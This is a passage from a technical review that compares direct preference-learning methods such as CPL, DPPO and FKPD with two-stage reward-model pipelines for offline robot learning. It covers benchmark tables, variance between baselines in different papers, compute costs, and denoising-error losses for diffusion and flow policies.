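| States, sparse | 83.2 / 75.0 | 29.8 / 19.5 | 77.9 / 79.0 | 79.1 / 76.2 | 56.4 / 55.5 | 81.2 / 73.4 | 67.9 / 63.1 |
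| Images, dense | 80.0 / 83.7 | 27.5 / 22.1 | 73.6 / 68.0 | 80.3 / 76.0 | 57.3 / 51.2 | 68.3 / 67.7 | 64.5 / 61.5 |
| Images, sparse | 78.5 / 80.0 | 31.3 / 27.2 | 70.2 / 74.8 | 79.5 / 80.3 | 61.0 / 54.8 | 72.0 / 72.5 | 65.4 / 64.9 |

CPL scored higher than P-IQL in 11 of the 12 comparisons with states, but in only 7 of the 12 with images. With images and sparse labels, their averages are nearly equal. CPL did slightly worse with images than with states, while P-IQL improved by about 5 points on dense data and 2 on sparse data. Hejna and colleagues think P-IQL improved because they randomly shifted the training images, which helps networks estimate values. This technique has no equivalent for states. If they are right, part of CPL's lead on states comes from a weakness in P-IQL's value networks that better training can reduce.

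CPL's lead over P-IQL was larger with dense comparisons, which Hejna and colleagues again attribute to more informative contrasts. However, CPL's average on states was slightly lower with dense data than with sparse data, and the gap grew because P-IQL's average fell by seven points. The dense dataset also had only an eighth as many segments, so P-IQL may have done worse because its data covered less of each task.

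In a cleaner test, which added comparisons to a fixed set of segments, CPL improved on almost every task, while P-IQL gained less and sometimes got worse. The researchers suspect that P-IQL's reward model underfit the larger label sets. They had tuned every method on 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings throughout, so training the reward model for longer might have narrowed the gap.

CPL did more than imitate the better segments. Cloning all the segments and then fine-tuning on the preferred ones averaged 51% to 54%. Cloning the best 5% or 10% of episodes, chosen using the true reward, averaged below 49%. Results were generally good except on Button Press, where every method ended far below the roughly 50% success rate of the policies that produced the data.

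Hejna and colleagues also ran PPO online, using a learned reward and a penalty for deviating from a reference policy. PPO collected 3.84 million steps of new experience, which gave it 25 times as much data as CPL had in the dense setting, but it still didn't consistently beat CPL. PPO was very sensitive to the strength of the penalty, so this result may be due as much to the difficulty of tuning PPO as to the strength of CPL.

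The main limitation is that the oracle judged segments exactly as CPL assumes people do. Hejna and colleagues reply that these labels should help P-IQL too, because its reward model then learns an approximate advantage, which Knox and colleagues found easier to learn from than the true reward. But the main tests didn't include labels based on total reward, which would have favored P-IQL over CPL. When Cho and colleagues reran CPL on the same recordings and labels, its averages were about 3 points lower on dense data and 6 points lower on sparse data, compared with an original lead of only 5 points on sparse states.

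### Inverse preference learning as labels increase

Hejna and Sadigh tested inverse preference learning on five MetaWorld tasks with 500 to 4,000 comparisons. A program again supplied the labels, this time scripted labels, which follow the task's true reward. Both inverse preference learning and P-IQL assume that people judge by total reward, so the labels favored neither method. Each cell gives the success rates of inverse preference learning and P-IQL, in that order. The last column gives the average standard deviation across five runs.

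| Comparisons | Button Press | Drawer Open | Sweep Into | Plate Slide | Assembly | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 53.3 / 66.0 | 62.1 / 65.9 | 34.5 / 33.0 | 52.9 / 54.6 | 0.9 / 0.6 | 40.7 / 44.0 | 4.2 / 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 60.1 / 49.3 | 78.7 / 87.2 | 48.2 / 46.2 | 55.8 / 57.2 | 1.5 / 0.7 | 48.9 / 48.1 | 7.2 / 5.8 |
| 2,000 | 70.2 / 54.7 | 89.5 / 89.7 | 58.8 / 63.2 | 55.4 / 23.9 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 55.1 / 46.3 | 4.0 / 13.1 |
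| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.3 | 96.6 / 94.6 | 65.9 / 70.8 | 54.9 / 55.2 | 5.5 / 2.6 | 62.6 / 60.3 | 4.5 / 5.4 |

The methods score close to each other at every dataset size except 2,000 comparisons, where inverse preference learning leads by almost 9 points. Most of that lead comes from Plate Slide, where P-IQL scored 57.2 with 1,000 comparisons, 23.9 with 2,000 and 55.2 with 4,000. Hejna and Sadigh point out that they drew the comparisons at random, so some sets may be harder to learn from than others.

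Inverse preference learning varied less between runs than P-IQL at three of the four dataset sizes. Its spread averaged 5.0 points over all sizes, against 7.5 for P-IQL. This is some evidence that removing the reward model makes results more predictable, but again the difference in averages comes mainly from the 2,000-comparison runs, where P-IQL did badly.

These results also don't isolate the effect of the extra labels. Both methods trained only on the compared segments, so raising the number of comparisons from 500 to 4,000 also gave them far more recorded behavior. In the usual offline setup, the recordings stay the same while the number of labels changes.

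### Human labels and a shifting baseline

Human labels are the more important test, because nobody knows exactly how people judge robot clips. Most papers use the labels that Kim, Park and colleagues released in 2023 with Preference Transformer, a two-stage method. It first trains a transformer as the reward model, so the score for a step can depend on earlier steps, and then trains the policy with Implicit Q-Learning.

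The table shows scores on the hopping and walking datasets from D4RL, where 100 means expert performance. The medium-replay data come from the training history of a partly trained policy and have 500 human comparisons. The medium-expert data add recordings from a much better policy and have only 100 comparisons. Each direct method is listed above the two-stage baselines from the same paper, and the averages are calculated from the four scores.

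| Method | Hopper, medium-replay | Hopper, medium-expert | Walker, medium-replay | Walker, medium-expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inverse preference learning** | 73.6 | 74.5 | 59.9 | 108.5 | 79.1 |
| P-IQL, same paper | 70.2 | 103.0 | 68.8 | 109.1 | 87.8 |
| Preference Transformer, same paper | 84.5 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 110.1 | 83.7 |
| **CPL** | 72.4 | 109.1 | 48.3 | 109.2 | 84.8 |
| P-IQL, same paper | 60.2 | 88.6 | 71.6 | 99.9 | 80.1 |
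| Preference Transformer, same paper | 78.9 | 86.7 | 76.6 | 110.2 | 88.1 |
| **DPPO** | 73.2 | 107.2 | 50.9 | 108.6 | 85.0 |
| Preference Transformer, same paper | 59.7 | 67.8 | 43.3 | 109.8 | 70.2 |

On walker-medium-replay, Preference Transformer scores 71.3 in the paper on inverse preference learning, 76.6 in the CPL paper and 43.3 in the DPPO paper. The DPPO paper's figure is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 39.8, which suggests that some runs went well and others failed almost completely. The standard error of the average is about 18 points, so bad luck could explain much of the difference.

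The baseline's average over the four datasets varies by 18 points, from 70.2 to 88.1, while the three direct methods are within 6 points of one another. In the DPPO paper, DPPO beats Preference Transformer by 15 points, but its average is 3 points below the baseline's average in the CPL paper. Two-stage methods have the two highest averages in the table. We therefore can't rank these methods by their best published scores, and when a paper reports beating the two-stage pipeline on these datasets, the result mostly shows that its method beat one team's version of the pipeline.

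Tuning can shift the baseline even further. Kim, Park and colleagues reported a score of 11.6 on hopper-medium-replay for a plain reward model with Implicit Q-Learning. Hejna and Sadigh's version of the same method scored 70.2, which they credit to careful tuning of the reward model and training on random windows of the labeled segments. A new method that scored 50 would beat the baseline only if it were compared with the earlier figure.

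*Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows similar shifts on crowdsourced labels with a different algorithm, Conservative Q-Learning. It lists published scores for two-stage baselines beside scores from new runs. With a transformer reward model, the score fell from 53.0 to 1.8 on hopper-medium-replay and rose from 1.8 to 38.2 on walker-medium-replay, from the published result to the new one. Scores on the plainer medium datasets moved much less, so the instability seems to depend strongly on the data.

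Comparisons within one paper avoid some of these problems because the same team usually runs both methods. By that standard, CPL averages nearly 5 points more than P-IQL but 3 points less than Preference Transformer. Inverse preference learning trails P-IQL by almost 9 points, nearly all because of hopper-medium-expert. On the four robot-arm datasets with human labels, it is much closer to P-IQL:

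| Robot-arm dataset | Inverse preference learning | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, skilled demonstrators | 97.6 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Lift, mixed demonstrators | 87.2 | 90.0 | 86.8 |
| Can, skilled demonstrators | 74.8 | 76.4 | 69.7 |
| Can, mixed demonstrators | 57.6 | 53.6 | 50.5 |

Over all eight datasets, inverse preference learning and Preference Transformer both average 79.2, and P-IQL averages 83.7. Hejna and Sadigh say that inverse preference learning did as well as P-IQL or better on six of the eight, but they count small losses as ties, and it scored strictly higher on only two.

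### Why walker-medium-replay is hard for direct methods

All three direct methods did poorly on walker-medium-replay. Hejna and colleagues suggest that its labels don't follow the regret model, having learned that one person produced them using rules planned in advance. This could also explain the low score of DPPO, which works best with labels that follow that model. It seems less likely to explain why inverse preference learning finished 9 points behind P-IQL, since that method assumes that people judge by total reward.

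CPL and DPPO were also similar in these tests. Because there were so few human labels, Hejna and colleagues trained a preference predictor like DPPO's, used it to label many more pairs, and then trained CPL on those labels. This version of CPL has no reward model, but it still has two stages. Its scores are within 3 points of DPPO's on all four datasets, which is unsurprising because the two losses are closely related. The human-label results therefore support this combination of a predictor and a direct loss, but they don't show that CPL can learn well from 100 human comparisons alone.

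An and colleagues also tested how the number of labels affects performance on two hopping datasets. DPPO had a higher average score than Preference Transformer at every number of labels tested. With 200 labels on hopper-medium-replay, the two-stage baseline learned to stand still. This illustrates how a learned reward can fail, but it comes from the paper in which this baseline did worst.

### A hand with 24 joints

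An and colleagues tested DPPO on Adroit, a simulated robot hand that has to manipulate a pen. They trained DPPO and Preference Transformer on human comparisons, and also ran two offline reinforcement learning algorithms that received the task's true reward.

| Method | Training signal | Pen, human demonstrations | Pen, cloned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | Human comparisons | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| Preference Transformer | Human comparisons | 53.0 | 42.9 |
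| Implicit Q-Learning | True reward | 53.8 | 51.3 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | True reward | 44.2 | 42.4 |

DPPO, which never received the reward, therefore beat methods that did. An and colleagues conjecture that value learning struggles with high-dimensional actions. Each command to the hand consists of 24 numbers, compared with 3 to 9 for the robots in their other tasks. A Q-function has to rate commands in this much larger space, while DPPO only has to measure distances from recorded commands.

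The kitchen tasks offer some support for the conjecture. They also have infrequent rewards and human demonstrations, but their actions have only nine dimensions. Implicit Q-Learning with the true reward averaged 54.7 on these tasks, and DPPO averaged 51.0. However, Conservative Q-Learning scored only 11.8, so value learning can fail badly even with nine-dimensional actions.

Imitation may explain more of the result than either preferences or the number of action dimensions. With λ at 0.1, DPPO's loss for the pen task is close to cloning the preferred segment. The FB-PbRL researchers found that most of the human labels for this task contradict the true reward. If the demonstrations are good, a policy that stays near them can do well even when the labels are of little use. The reward-based results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 37 for Implicit Q-Learning.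 An and colleagues left out Adroit's other tasks because standard offline algorithms failed on them even with the reward, so the evidence about high-dimensional actions comes from two datasets for one task.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Later papers have used direct methods as baselines. The researchers usually have their own new method to promote, so how the older methods rank against each other is more informative than the new method's better results.

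The least favorable results for direct methods are in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a two-stage method called APPO. The paper reports results on eight MetaWorld tasks. For each pair of 25-step segments, a script marked the one with the higher total reward as preferred, or labeled the pair a tie if the totals were close. The table averages the success rates from the individual tasks.

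| Method | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Inverse preference learning | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Preference Transformer | 40.9 | 38.7 |
| P-IQL | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| APPO | 53.9 | 56.1 |
| Implicit Q-Learning with the true reward | 86.1 | 86.1 |

P-IQL did much better than either direct method. On Drawer Open with 500 comparisons, it succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 36% for DPPO and 19% for inverse preference learning. Hejna and Sadigh had found almost no difference between inverse preference learning and P-IQL on a task with the same name and number of comparisons, but they used different recordings.

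Inverse preference learning and P-IQL both assume that labels depend on total reward, so the type of label can't explain why inverse preference learning did so much worse. Scripted labels are less suitable for DPPO, but An and colleagues found that it still beat its baselines with such labels on their own tasks. The APPO researchers ran P-IQL themselves but copied the scores for DPPO, inverse preference learning and Preference Transformer from a 2024 paper by Choi and colleagues, so some of the gap may come from differences in implementation or tuning.

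The choice of dataset probably matters too. APPO's tests use these datasets because a policy can't learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. On many other datasets it can, because offline reinforcement learning keeps the policy close to recorded behavior, which may already be good. Li and colleagues (2024) call this the survival instinct. On such datasets, a direct method could learn little from the preferences and still score well by imitation. FB-PbRL's tests fit this explanation, since DPPO trailed the best two-stage baseline in every domain when the data came from aimless exploration.

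In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a more favorable result for direct methods with only ten comparisons per task. They tested ten MetaWorld tasks with scripted labels and measured normalized return rather than success. Preference Transformer averaged 31.5 across the tasks, inverse preference learning 55.9 and CPL 56.6. Both direct methods beat Preference Transformer on every task. But LiRE, Choi and colleagues' two-stage method, averaged 60.5 and beat both direct methods on every task. LiRE uses comparisons to build a ranked list of segments, which gives more information per label than separate pairs.

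OPRIDE averaged 67.3 and beat the direct methods on nine of the ten tasks. For comparison, it selects pairs of segments on which its value networks disagree. In a separate test on seven tasks, replacing this selection with random comparisons lowered OPRIDE's average from 83.5 to 58.1. So OPRIDE's lead over CPL may come mostly from selecting better comparisons, and CPL might also improve if it trained on the same ones. But CPL has no value networks, so it would need another measure of uncertainty to select them.

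Benchmark scores are hard to interpret without a check for the survival instinct, which Yang, Hu and colleagues also did by setting every reward to zero. On the Push task, offline reinforcement learning with zero rewards scored 57.5 without using any comparisons, while the direct methods CPL and inverse preference learning scored 39.2 and 38.5 with ten comparisons. OPRIDE scored 59.1, hardly better than zero rewards. But on the Sweep task, zero rewards scored 29.0 and both direct methods scored nearly 70, so the preferences clearly helped.

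### Labels from a vision-language model

Oracle labels require knowing the true reward or having an expert critic, and human labels take people's time. A vision-language model can instead compare clips using a written description of the task. *VLP* (2025) tested P-IQL, inverse preference learning and CPL with 100 labels per task. It reports that P-IQL and CPL did about as well with a vision-language model's labels as with scripted ones, and sometimes better. It suggests this is because MetaWorld's built-in rewards don't always represent the task accurately.

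In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained policies with CPL's loss on labels from Google's Gemini. Their method, PLARE, shows Gemini the first, middle and last frames of two segments. Gemini describes and compares the segments, and a second prompt turns its answer into a label. The researchers collected 10,000 labels per task on four of the MetaWorld datasets from the CPL study, and used the same labels for a two-stage method, RL-VLM-F with Implicit Q-Learning. The policies used the simulator's state, and only Gemini used the images.

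| Task | Correct Gemini labels | PLARE | Two-stage, Gemini labels | CPL, oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 70.0 | 84.9 | 67.4 | 87.0 |
| Sweep Into | 69.4 | 65.5 | 65.1 | 84.0 |
| Plate Slide | 80.7 | 58.7 | 49.0 | 57.0 |
| Door Open | 70.0 | 70.9 | 65.2 | 85.0 |
| Average | 72.5 | 70.0 | 61.7 | 78.3 |

PLARE averaged 8 points more than the two-stage method. Both beat behavior cloning, which averaged 51.9, so Gemini's labels were useful to both. This comparison is fairer than most because both methods learned from the same recordings and imperfect labels. Tuning remains a concern. PLARE discarded the pairs that Gemini called ties, and its final results use the best dropout rate for each task. With ties included and a single dropout rate of 0.25, it averaged 65.7, which halves its lead. Luu and colleagues acknowledge that the two-stage method may also need more tuning for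 offline data.

The results also give some evidence of how well CPL's usual policies cope with wrong labels, a question RoDiF's experiments left open. More than a quarter of Gemini's labels were wrong, yet the average success rate was only 8 points lower than with oracle labels. The error rate alone doesn't predict the loss on a given task. Success fell by 2 points on Drawer Open, 18 on Sweep Into and 14 on Door Open, although about 30% of the labels were wrong on each. It may matter more whether Gemini makes scattered mistakes or keeps misjudging the same kind of behavior.

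When Luu and colleagues reran CPL with oracle labels, it averaged 78.3 on these four tasks, compared with about 74 in the original study with either type of dataset. Cho and colleagues' rerun scored lower than the original. So CPL's scores also vary by several points between teams, though much less than Preference Transformer's do on the D4RL datasets.

### A test on a real robot

Luu and colleagues also tested PLARE on a real seven-joint Sawyer arm, with two tasks: lifting a banana from a plate and pulling open a drawer. They recorded 100 episodes by controlling the arm from a keyboard, and about 60% succeeded. Gemini labeled 1,000 comparisons. The policy used a camera image and the gripper's position, velocity and status, and sent commands ten times per second.

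PLARE had the highest success rate in ten trials per method. The two-stage method using the same labels also learned the tasks, while a reward based on how well each image matched the task description failed completely. These results show that CPL's loss can train a physical robot from camera images and AI labels. They are weak evidence that CPL is better than the two-stage pipeline, because each trial changes the success rate by 10 percentage points, and the standard error is about 14 points for a policy with a true success rate of 70%. Luu and colleagues describe the tasks as relatively simple and the results as a proof of concept.

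### What removing the networks saves

Direct methods have a more consistent advantage in compute use. The table gives the reported parameter counts and training times. The two methods in each pair ran on the same type of machine.

| Setting | Method | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld images, 200,000 steps | P-IQL | 9.6 million | 16.5 hours |
| | CPL | 2.1 million | 10.2 hours |
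| Drawer Open from states, 500,000 steps | Two-stage, Gemini labels | 1.42 million | 1.3 hours |
| | PLARE | 0.28 million | 0.4 hours |

With images, CPL had less than a quarter of P-IQL's parameters but trained only about 1.6 times as fast. CPL needs a lot of GPU memory for long segments because it calculates its loss over whole segments.

Inverse preference learning has only about a fifth fewer parameters than P-IQL, since it keeps the critics and the value network. The difference is much larger for methods with more elaborate reward models. Preference Transformer has 2.94 million parameters, over ten times as many as inverse preference learning, and a two-stage method with a recurrent reward model has 509,000.

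Hejna and Sadigh also compared very small networks, with 14,025 parameters for inverse preference learning and 14,012 for P-IQL. P-IQL did worse at this size because its networks were too small to fit the data, and it caught up only when it had more parameters than inverse preference learning. This could matter for a robot that trains on its own limited hardware, but a laboratory can easily train a reward network of this size.

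Collecting the labels can take much longer than training. Gemini took about ten hours to label 10,000 comparisons for PLARE, while the direct method saved 0.9 hours of training. A direct method that needed 10% more labels would lose that saving, because the extra labeling would take about an hour.

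## How far do direct methods scale to diffusion and flow policies?

Most policies in the benchmark tests, though not RoDiF's, output a bell curve over actions, so computing a log-probability takes one line of arithmetic. Many newer robot policies generate actions by diffusion or flow matching instead. For these, the log-probability that contrastive preference learning (CPL) and direct preference optimization (DPO) need requires too much computation during training. Researchers therefore substitute the policy's error in removing noise from an action.

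### Turning noise into an action

A diffusion policy learns from noisy copies of recorded actions. Each training step mixes an action a with random noise n:

x = √(1−u) a + √u n

Here u ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how noisy the result is. The network receives x, u and the state, and learns to predict n. To choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

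A flow-matching policy mixes the recorded action a with noise n along a straight line, x = (1−u)a + u·n, and learns to predict the velocity a − n, which points from the noise to the action. Suppose the recorded steering command is 0.2 and the noise is 1.0. The velocity is −0.8, and ten steps, each adding a tenth of the velocity, move the value from 1.0 to 0.2. According to *Flowing With Purpose* (2026), flow matching generates actions faster than diffusion because it needs fewer steps.

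Unlike a single bell curve, a diffusion or flow policy can split its probability between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, because different starting noise can lead to different actions. Both also handle large outputs. For example, Wu and colleagues' policy for their two-armed robot plans one second of motion at a time, as a block of 50 commands called an action chunk, which contains about 1,000 numbers.

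### Why the log-probability costs so much

A language model outputs the probability of each word directly. A diffusion policy can reach the same action by many denoising paths, so finding the action's probability means adding up the probabilities of all those paths, as *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) explains for images. A flow policy has only one path to each action, but the action's probability depends on how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around that path. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that calculating this requires solving a differential equation while adding up a term that takes a lot of compute. CPL would have to repeat this calculation for every step of both segments at every update.

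### Denoising error as a substitute

The usual way around this comes from Diffusion-DPO, a method for training image generators. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, adapted it to robots. Their derivation has four steps:

1. Treat the whole denoising path as the policy's choice. Its probability is a product of small bell-curve steps, each easy to compute.
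2. The recording contains only the finished action, so the path is unknown. Instead of working out which paths the policy could have taken, add noise to the recorded action and use the resulting path.
3. Move the average over noise levels outside the logistic loss. Because the loss is convex, this gives an upper bound on it, and each update then needs only one random noise level.
4. Replace each step's log-probability with the squared error of the predicted noise, leaving out a weight that depends on the noise level.

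Write e_π(s,a) for the policy's average squared error on a recorded action, and e_μ(s,a) for the reference policy's. The substitute for the log-ratio is

log[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] ≈ C[e_μ(s,a) − e_π(s,a)]

where C is a constant. An action counts as more likely than before if the policy has become better at recovering it from noise. *FlowCPO* (2026) describes the same substitution for flow matching, with the error in the predicted velocity in place of the error in the predicted noise. Putting it into the CPL loss with a reference policy gives

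−log logistic(β{Σ⁺ γᵗ[e_μ(s,a) − e_π(s,a)] − Σ⁻ γᵗ[e_μ(s,a) − e_π(s,a)]})

where β combines C with CPL's temperature α.

Suppose two segments have one step each, β = 10, and the reference policy's error is 0.30 on both actions. If the trained policy's error is 0.25 on the preferred action and 0.35 on the rejected one, the actions' implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. The predicted preference is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31, as in the earlier example with the two clips.

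Denoising error is least reliable as a substitute for log-probability on rejected actions. With the right weights, the negative of this error is a lower bound on the log-probability, up to a constant. Reducing the error on a preferred action raises the bound. Increasing the error on a rejected action lowers the bound, but the true log-probability may stay well above it.

Step 2 also assumes that the policy's denoising paths resemble the ones made by adding noise. Shan and colleagues argue that this holds after thorough behavior cloning, as long as later training keeps the policy close to the data. The approximation therefore gets worse as preference training changes the policy more. *DiPOD* (2026), which covers online reinforcement learning for diffusion policies, tries to keep the bound close to the true log-probability throughout training.

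Likelihood displacement can still happen with this loss. If the policy's errors in the example rise to 0.50 and 0.60, the implicit rewards are −2 and −3, but the loss is still 0.31. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) makes the same point about image generators, where widening the margin between two images doesn't preserve the preferred one.

### Keeping a diffusion policy near its data

Shan and colleagues' method, FKPD, first clones all the recorded behavior and then trains on comparisons. Their derivation treats the normalizing term Z as equal for both segments, which is wrong when the segments pass through different states. But the preference part of their loss has the same form as CPL's, so that part still makes sense if people judge segments by regret.

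FKPD doesn't subtract the reference policy's errors. It adds the policy's average error on the whole dataset, ē, as a penalty with weight w:

−log logistic(−ρ[e⁺ − e⁻ + wē])

Here e⁺ and e⁻ are the policy's errors on the preferred and rejected segments. The penalty comes from the forward KL divergence, which is large when the policy gives little probability to recorded actions. DPO's objective uses the reverse divergence, which is large when the policy takes actions that the reference rarely takes.

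The researchers compared FKPD with a Diffusion-DPO loss and an unregularized loss. The table shows how much preference training changed the cloned policy's success rate or return, as a percentage of its starting value.

| Task | FKPD | Diffusion-DPO | No regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40 | +22 | −42 |
| Drawer Open | +47 | +7 | −74 |
| Button Press | +59 | +61 | −100 |
| Walker, medium-replay | +75 | −89 | −95 |
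| Hopper, medium-replay | +65 | −34 | −98 |
| Cheetah, medium-replay | +15 | −45 | −101 |

Diffusion-DPO made the policy worse on all three locomotion tasks. As with Gaussian policies, the reference policy only shifts the loss and doesn't keep the trained policy close to it. On the two tasks where error was tracked, Diffusion-DPO ranked more pairs correctly as training went on, but its error rose on both preferred and rejected segments.

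On CPL's sparse MetaWorld data, FKPD averaged 71.3% over the six tasks, compared with 67.9% for CPL and 63.1% for P-IQL. CPL did better on Bin Picking and Sweep Into. FKPD's figures are final scores, while CPL's are the peaks that Hejna and colleagues published, so the real gap may be larger. On six locomotion datasets, FKPD averaged 83.1, compared with 78.0 for CPL and 76.7 for P-IQL. However, on these datasets FKPD also used a critic, trained by inverse preference learning, to filter out poor actions.

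A more expressive policy didn't always help. FKPD scored 53.1 and 56.5 on the two pen datasets, about 20 points below the 76.3 and 75.1 that An and colleagues reported for DPPO with a simpler policy. (Shan and colleagues list the DPPO scores under CPL.) FKPD scored higher on the kitchen tasks.

Some of FKPD's success may come from cloning. The average error ē is always positive and ρ is 500, so unless the errors are tiny, the loss is roughly linear in them, ρ(e⁺ − e⁻ + wē). The segments come from the same recordings, so ē is on average about halfway between e⁺ and e⁻. At w = 1, the usual MetaWorld setting, the loss is then proportional to 1.5e⁺ − 0.5e⁻, which gives rejected segments a third of the weight of preferred ones. At w = 2, the locomotion setting, it is proportional to 2e⁺, which is just cloning of the preferred segments. On Door Open, success stayed between 79% and 84% for values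 of ρ from 10 to 5,000, which supports this reading, since ρ would only rescale a linear loss. The cloning baseline on MetaWorld was a Gaussian policy, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the preference loss and how much from the diffusion policy.

FKPD's policies took the simulator's state as input, and each learned one task. CPL had already trained policies from images, but with much smaller networks than today's general-purpose robot models.

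### Comparisons without a person

Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, trained both diffusion and flow policies with the substituted CPL loss. Their method, PGPG, generates preferences automatically by comparing camera images from each attempt with those from successful demonstrations. It uses these images to measure progress, which rises only if the robot goes through the stages of the task in order. A segment's score is the progress gained from its start to its end, measured against the best-fitting demonstration. PGPG labels the higher-scoring segment in each pair as preferred and discards pairs with nearly equal scores.

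These labels suit CPL well. If progress stands in for V\* and there is no reward within the segment, the progress gained is the negative of the segment's regret. Summing the progress scores over every step would instead favor segments that start close to the goal. Labeling by that sum gave a 32.0% success rate on Lift, compared with 96.7% for labeling by progress gained and 44.0% before preference training.

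The main tests covered five Robomimic tasks. For each task, Luu and colleagues trained a policy to a success rate of about 40%, had it make 500 attempts, and combined those attempts with about 120 demonstrations (80 for Tool Hang). PGPG raised the diffusion policy's success rate to 96.7% on Lift, 89.3% on Can, 72.0% on Square, 58.7% on Transport and 56.0% on Tool Hang.

PGPG scored higher on average than filtered behavior cloning, which copies the demonstrations and the successful attempts. The cloning baseline had the advantage of using the simulator to identify those successes. PGPG roughly matched CPL trained on labels from the true reward on Lift, Can and Square, except with the flow policy on Square. It did better than CPL on Transport and Tool Hang, where the benchmark rewards only success, so both segments in most pairs get the same reward.

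The demonstrations contributed much of the gain on Lift. When the researchers used them to generate labels but trained only on the robot's own attempts, success on Lift fell from 44.0% to 32.7%. Success on Can and Square still rose, to 64.7% and 51.3%. With 40 demonstrations in the training data, success on Lift reached 95.3%.

### One model for ten tasks

Luu and colleagues then applied PGPG to GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters. It takes camera images and a written instruction, and its action head, a flow-matching network, generates the motion. They trained it on all ten tasks of LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark with tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door.

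The researchers had only five demonstrations and 20 attempts by the pretrained policy for each task. Of the 200 attempts across all tasks, 75 succeeded. PGPG produced 47,878 comparisons from these data, each between two segments that had to start at about the same level of progress. The researchers trained only the action head, gave the rejected segment a weight of 0.25, and limited how much any one step could contribute to the loss.

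The table shows success rates in percent for the average and five of the tasks.

| Task | Pretrained | Filtered cloning | PGPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 50.5 | 64.8 | 72.1 |
| Soup and tomato sauce in basket | 18.0 | 37.3 | 64.7 |
| Soup and cream cheese in basket | 40.0 | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Two mugs on two plates | 64.0 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Book in caddy | 53.3 | 72.7 | 58.7 |
| Two moka pots on stove | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

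PGPG performed best on seven tasks. Filtered cloning was better with the mugs and much better with the book. Neither method learned to put both moka pots on the stove, which the pretrained policy had failed to do in all 20 attempts. Apart from the five demonstrations, the data for that task included attempts that made partial progress but none that succeeded.

This result shows that the substituted CPL loss can improve a large model that learns many tasks from images, with little new robot experience. But the loss improved on filtered cloning by 7 points, about a third of the total gain, and filtered cloning discarded the 125 failed attempts. Cloning the segments that gained the most progress would have tested more directly whether the contrast itself helps.

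### Correcting a large model on a real robot

Wu and colleagues tested a direct loss on physical robots with two vision-language-action models, π0 and π0.5. Their method, FlowPRO, uses the substitute for flow policies and measures the velocity error over a whole action chunk. The total loss is the cloning error on the preferred action plus one third of the sum of the DPO loss and the proximal regularizer.

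In each pair, the operator's correction is preferred to the failed attempt, and both start from the same state. The two attempts then diverge, so later states on the failed path have no preferred action. Wu and colleagues construct one for each of these states by drawing a smooth curve from the failed path to the corrected path and then following the correction. On the corrected path and in the original demonstrations, they use the same action as both preferred and rejected, so the DPO term cancels and only the cloning loss and the regularizer remain.

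The robot packed cosmetics, put a cap on a pen, plugged a lamp into a USB socket, and packed a pencil case. The starting policies had learned from about 300 to 770 demonstrations per task. Three rounds of correction added 90 to 161 pairs per task. The table shows the average success rate over the four tasks. Each task's result combines three training runs of 100 attempts.

| Method | How it uses the corrections | π0 | π0.5 |
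|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Clones them along with the demonstrations | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| DAgger-Buffered | Clones them, sampling new ones more often | 88.3 | 90.3 |
| PI0.6\* | Clones both halves, marked good or bad | 91.3 | 91.8 |
| TPO | Compares whole attempts | 90.3 | 92.3 |
| FlowPRO | Compares actions in the same state | 95.5 | 96.5 |

FlowPRO had the highest success rate on every task with both models. Its average success rate was 6 to 7 percentage points higher than that of cloning with the same sampling schedule, so it failed about 4% of the time instead of 10%.

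TPO most resembles CPL, because it adds up the implicit rewards over an attempt before comparing. Here it used the same regularized loss as FlowPRO, so FlowPRO's lead of 4 to 5 points suggests that comparing individual states works better when the data allow it. Wu and colleagues argue that summing over a long attempt dilutes the signal for each state. Summing also takes so much memory that they had to leave out some states.

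None of the baselines learned a reward or value function. The original PI0.6\* does learn a value function, but Wu and colleagues replaced it with the operator's labels. Their results are therefore evidence for adding a contrastive loss to cloning, but not for skipping the reward model. FlowPRO also requires more from people than ordinary comparisons do, because the operator has to perform the task correctly.

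### Steering beyond what the robot already does

People comparing a policy's own attempts can only choose among behaviors it already produces. If the robot always lifts a cube 10 or 11 cm, nobody can prefer a clip of a 20 cm lift. *PrefPI* addresses this by repeating the comparison as the policy changes and exaggerating whatever distinguishes the preferred attempts.

In each round, the robot makes 30 to 50 attempts and a person picks the best ones, 40% of the successful ones in the large-model tests. The network then learns to generate two kinds of behavior. With a marker added to the instruction, it copies the preferred attempts. Without the marker, it copies all the successful attempts collected so far. When the robot acts, a technique called classifier-free guidance combines the two predictions:

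v = v_all + w(v_preferred − v_all)

At w = 1, the policy copies the preferred attempts. The large model used w = 5. At that setting, if the ordinary prediction is to move upward at 1.0 and the preferred one is 1.1, the robot moves at 1.5. The next round of attempts includes higher lifts for the person to choose from.

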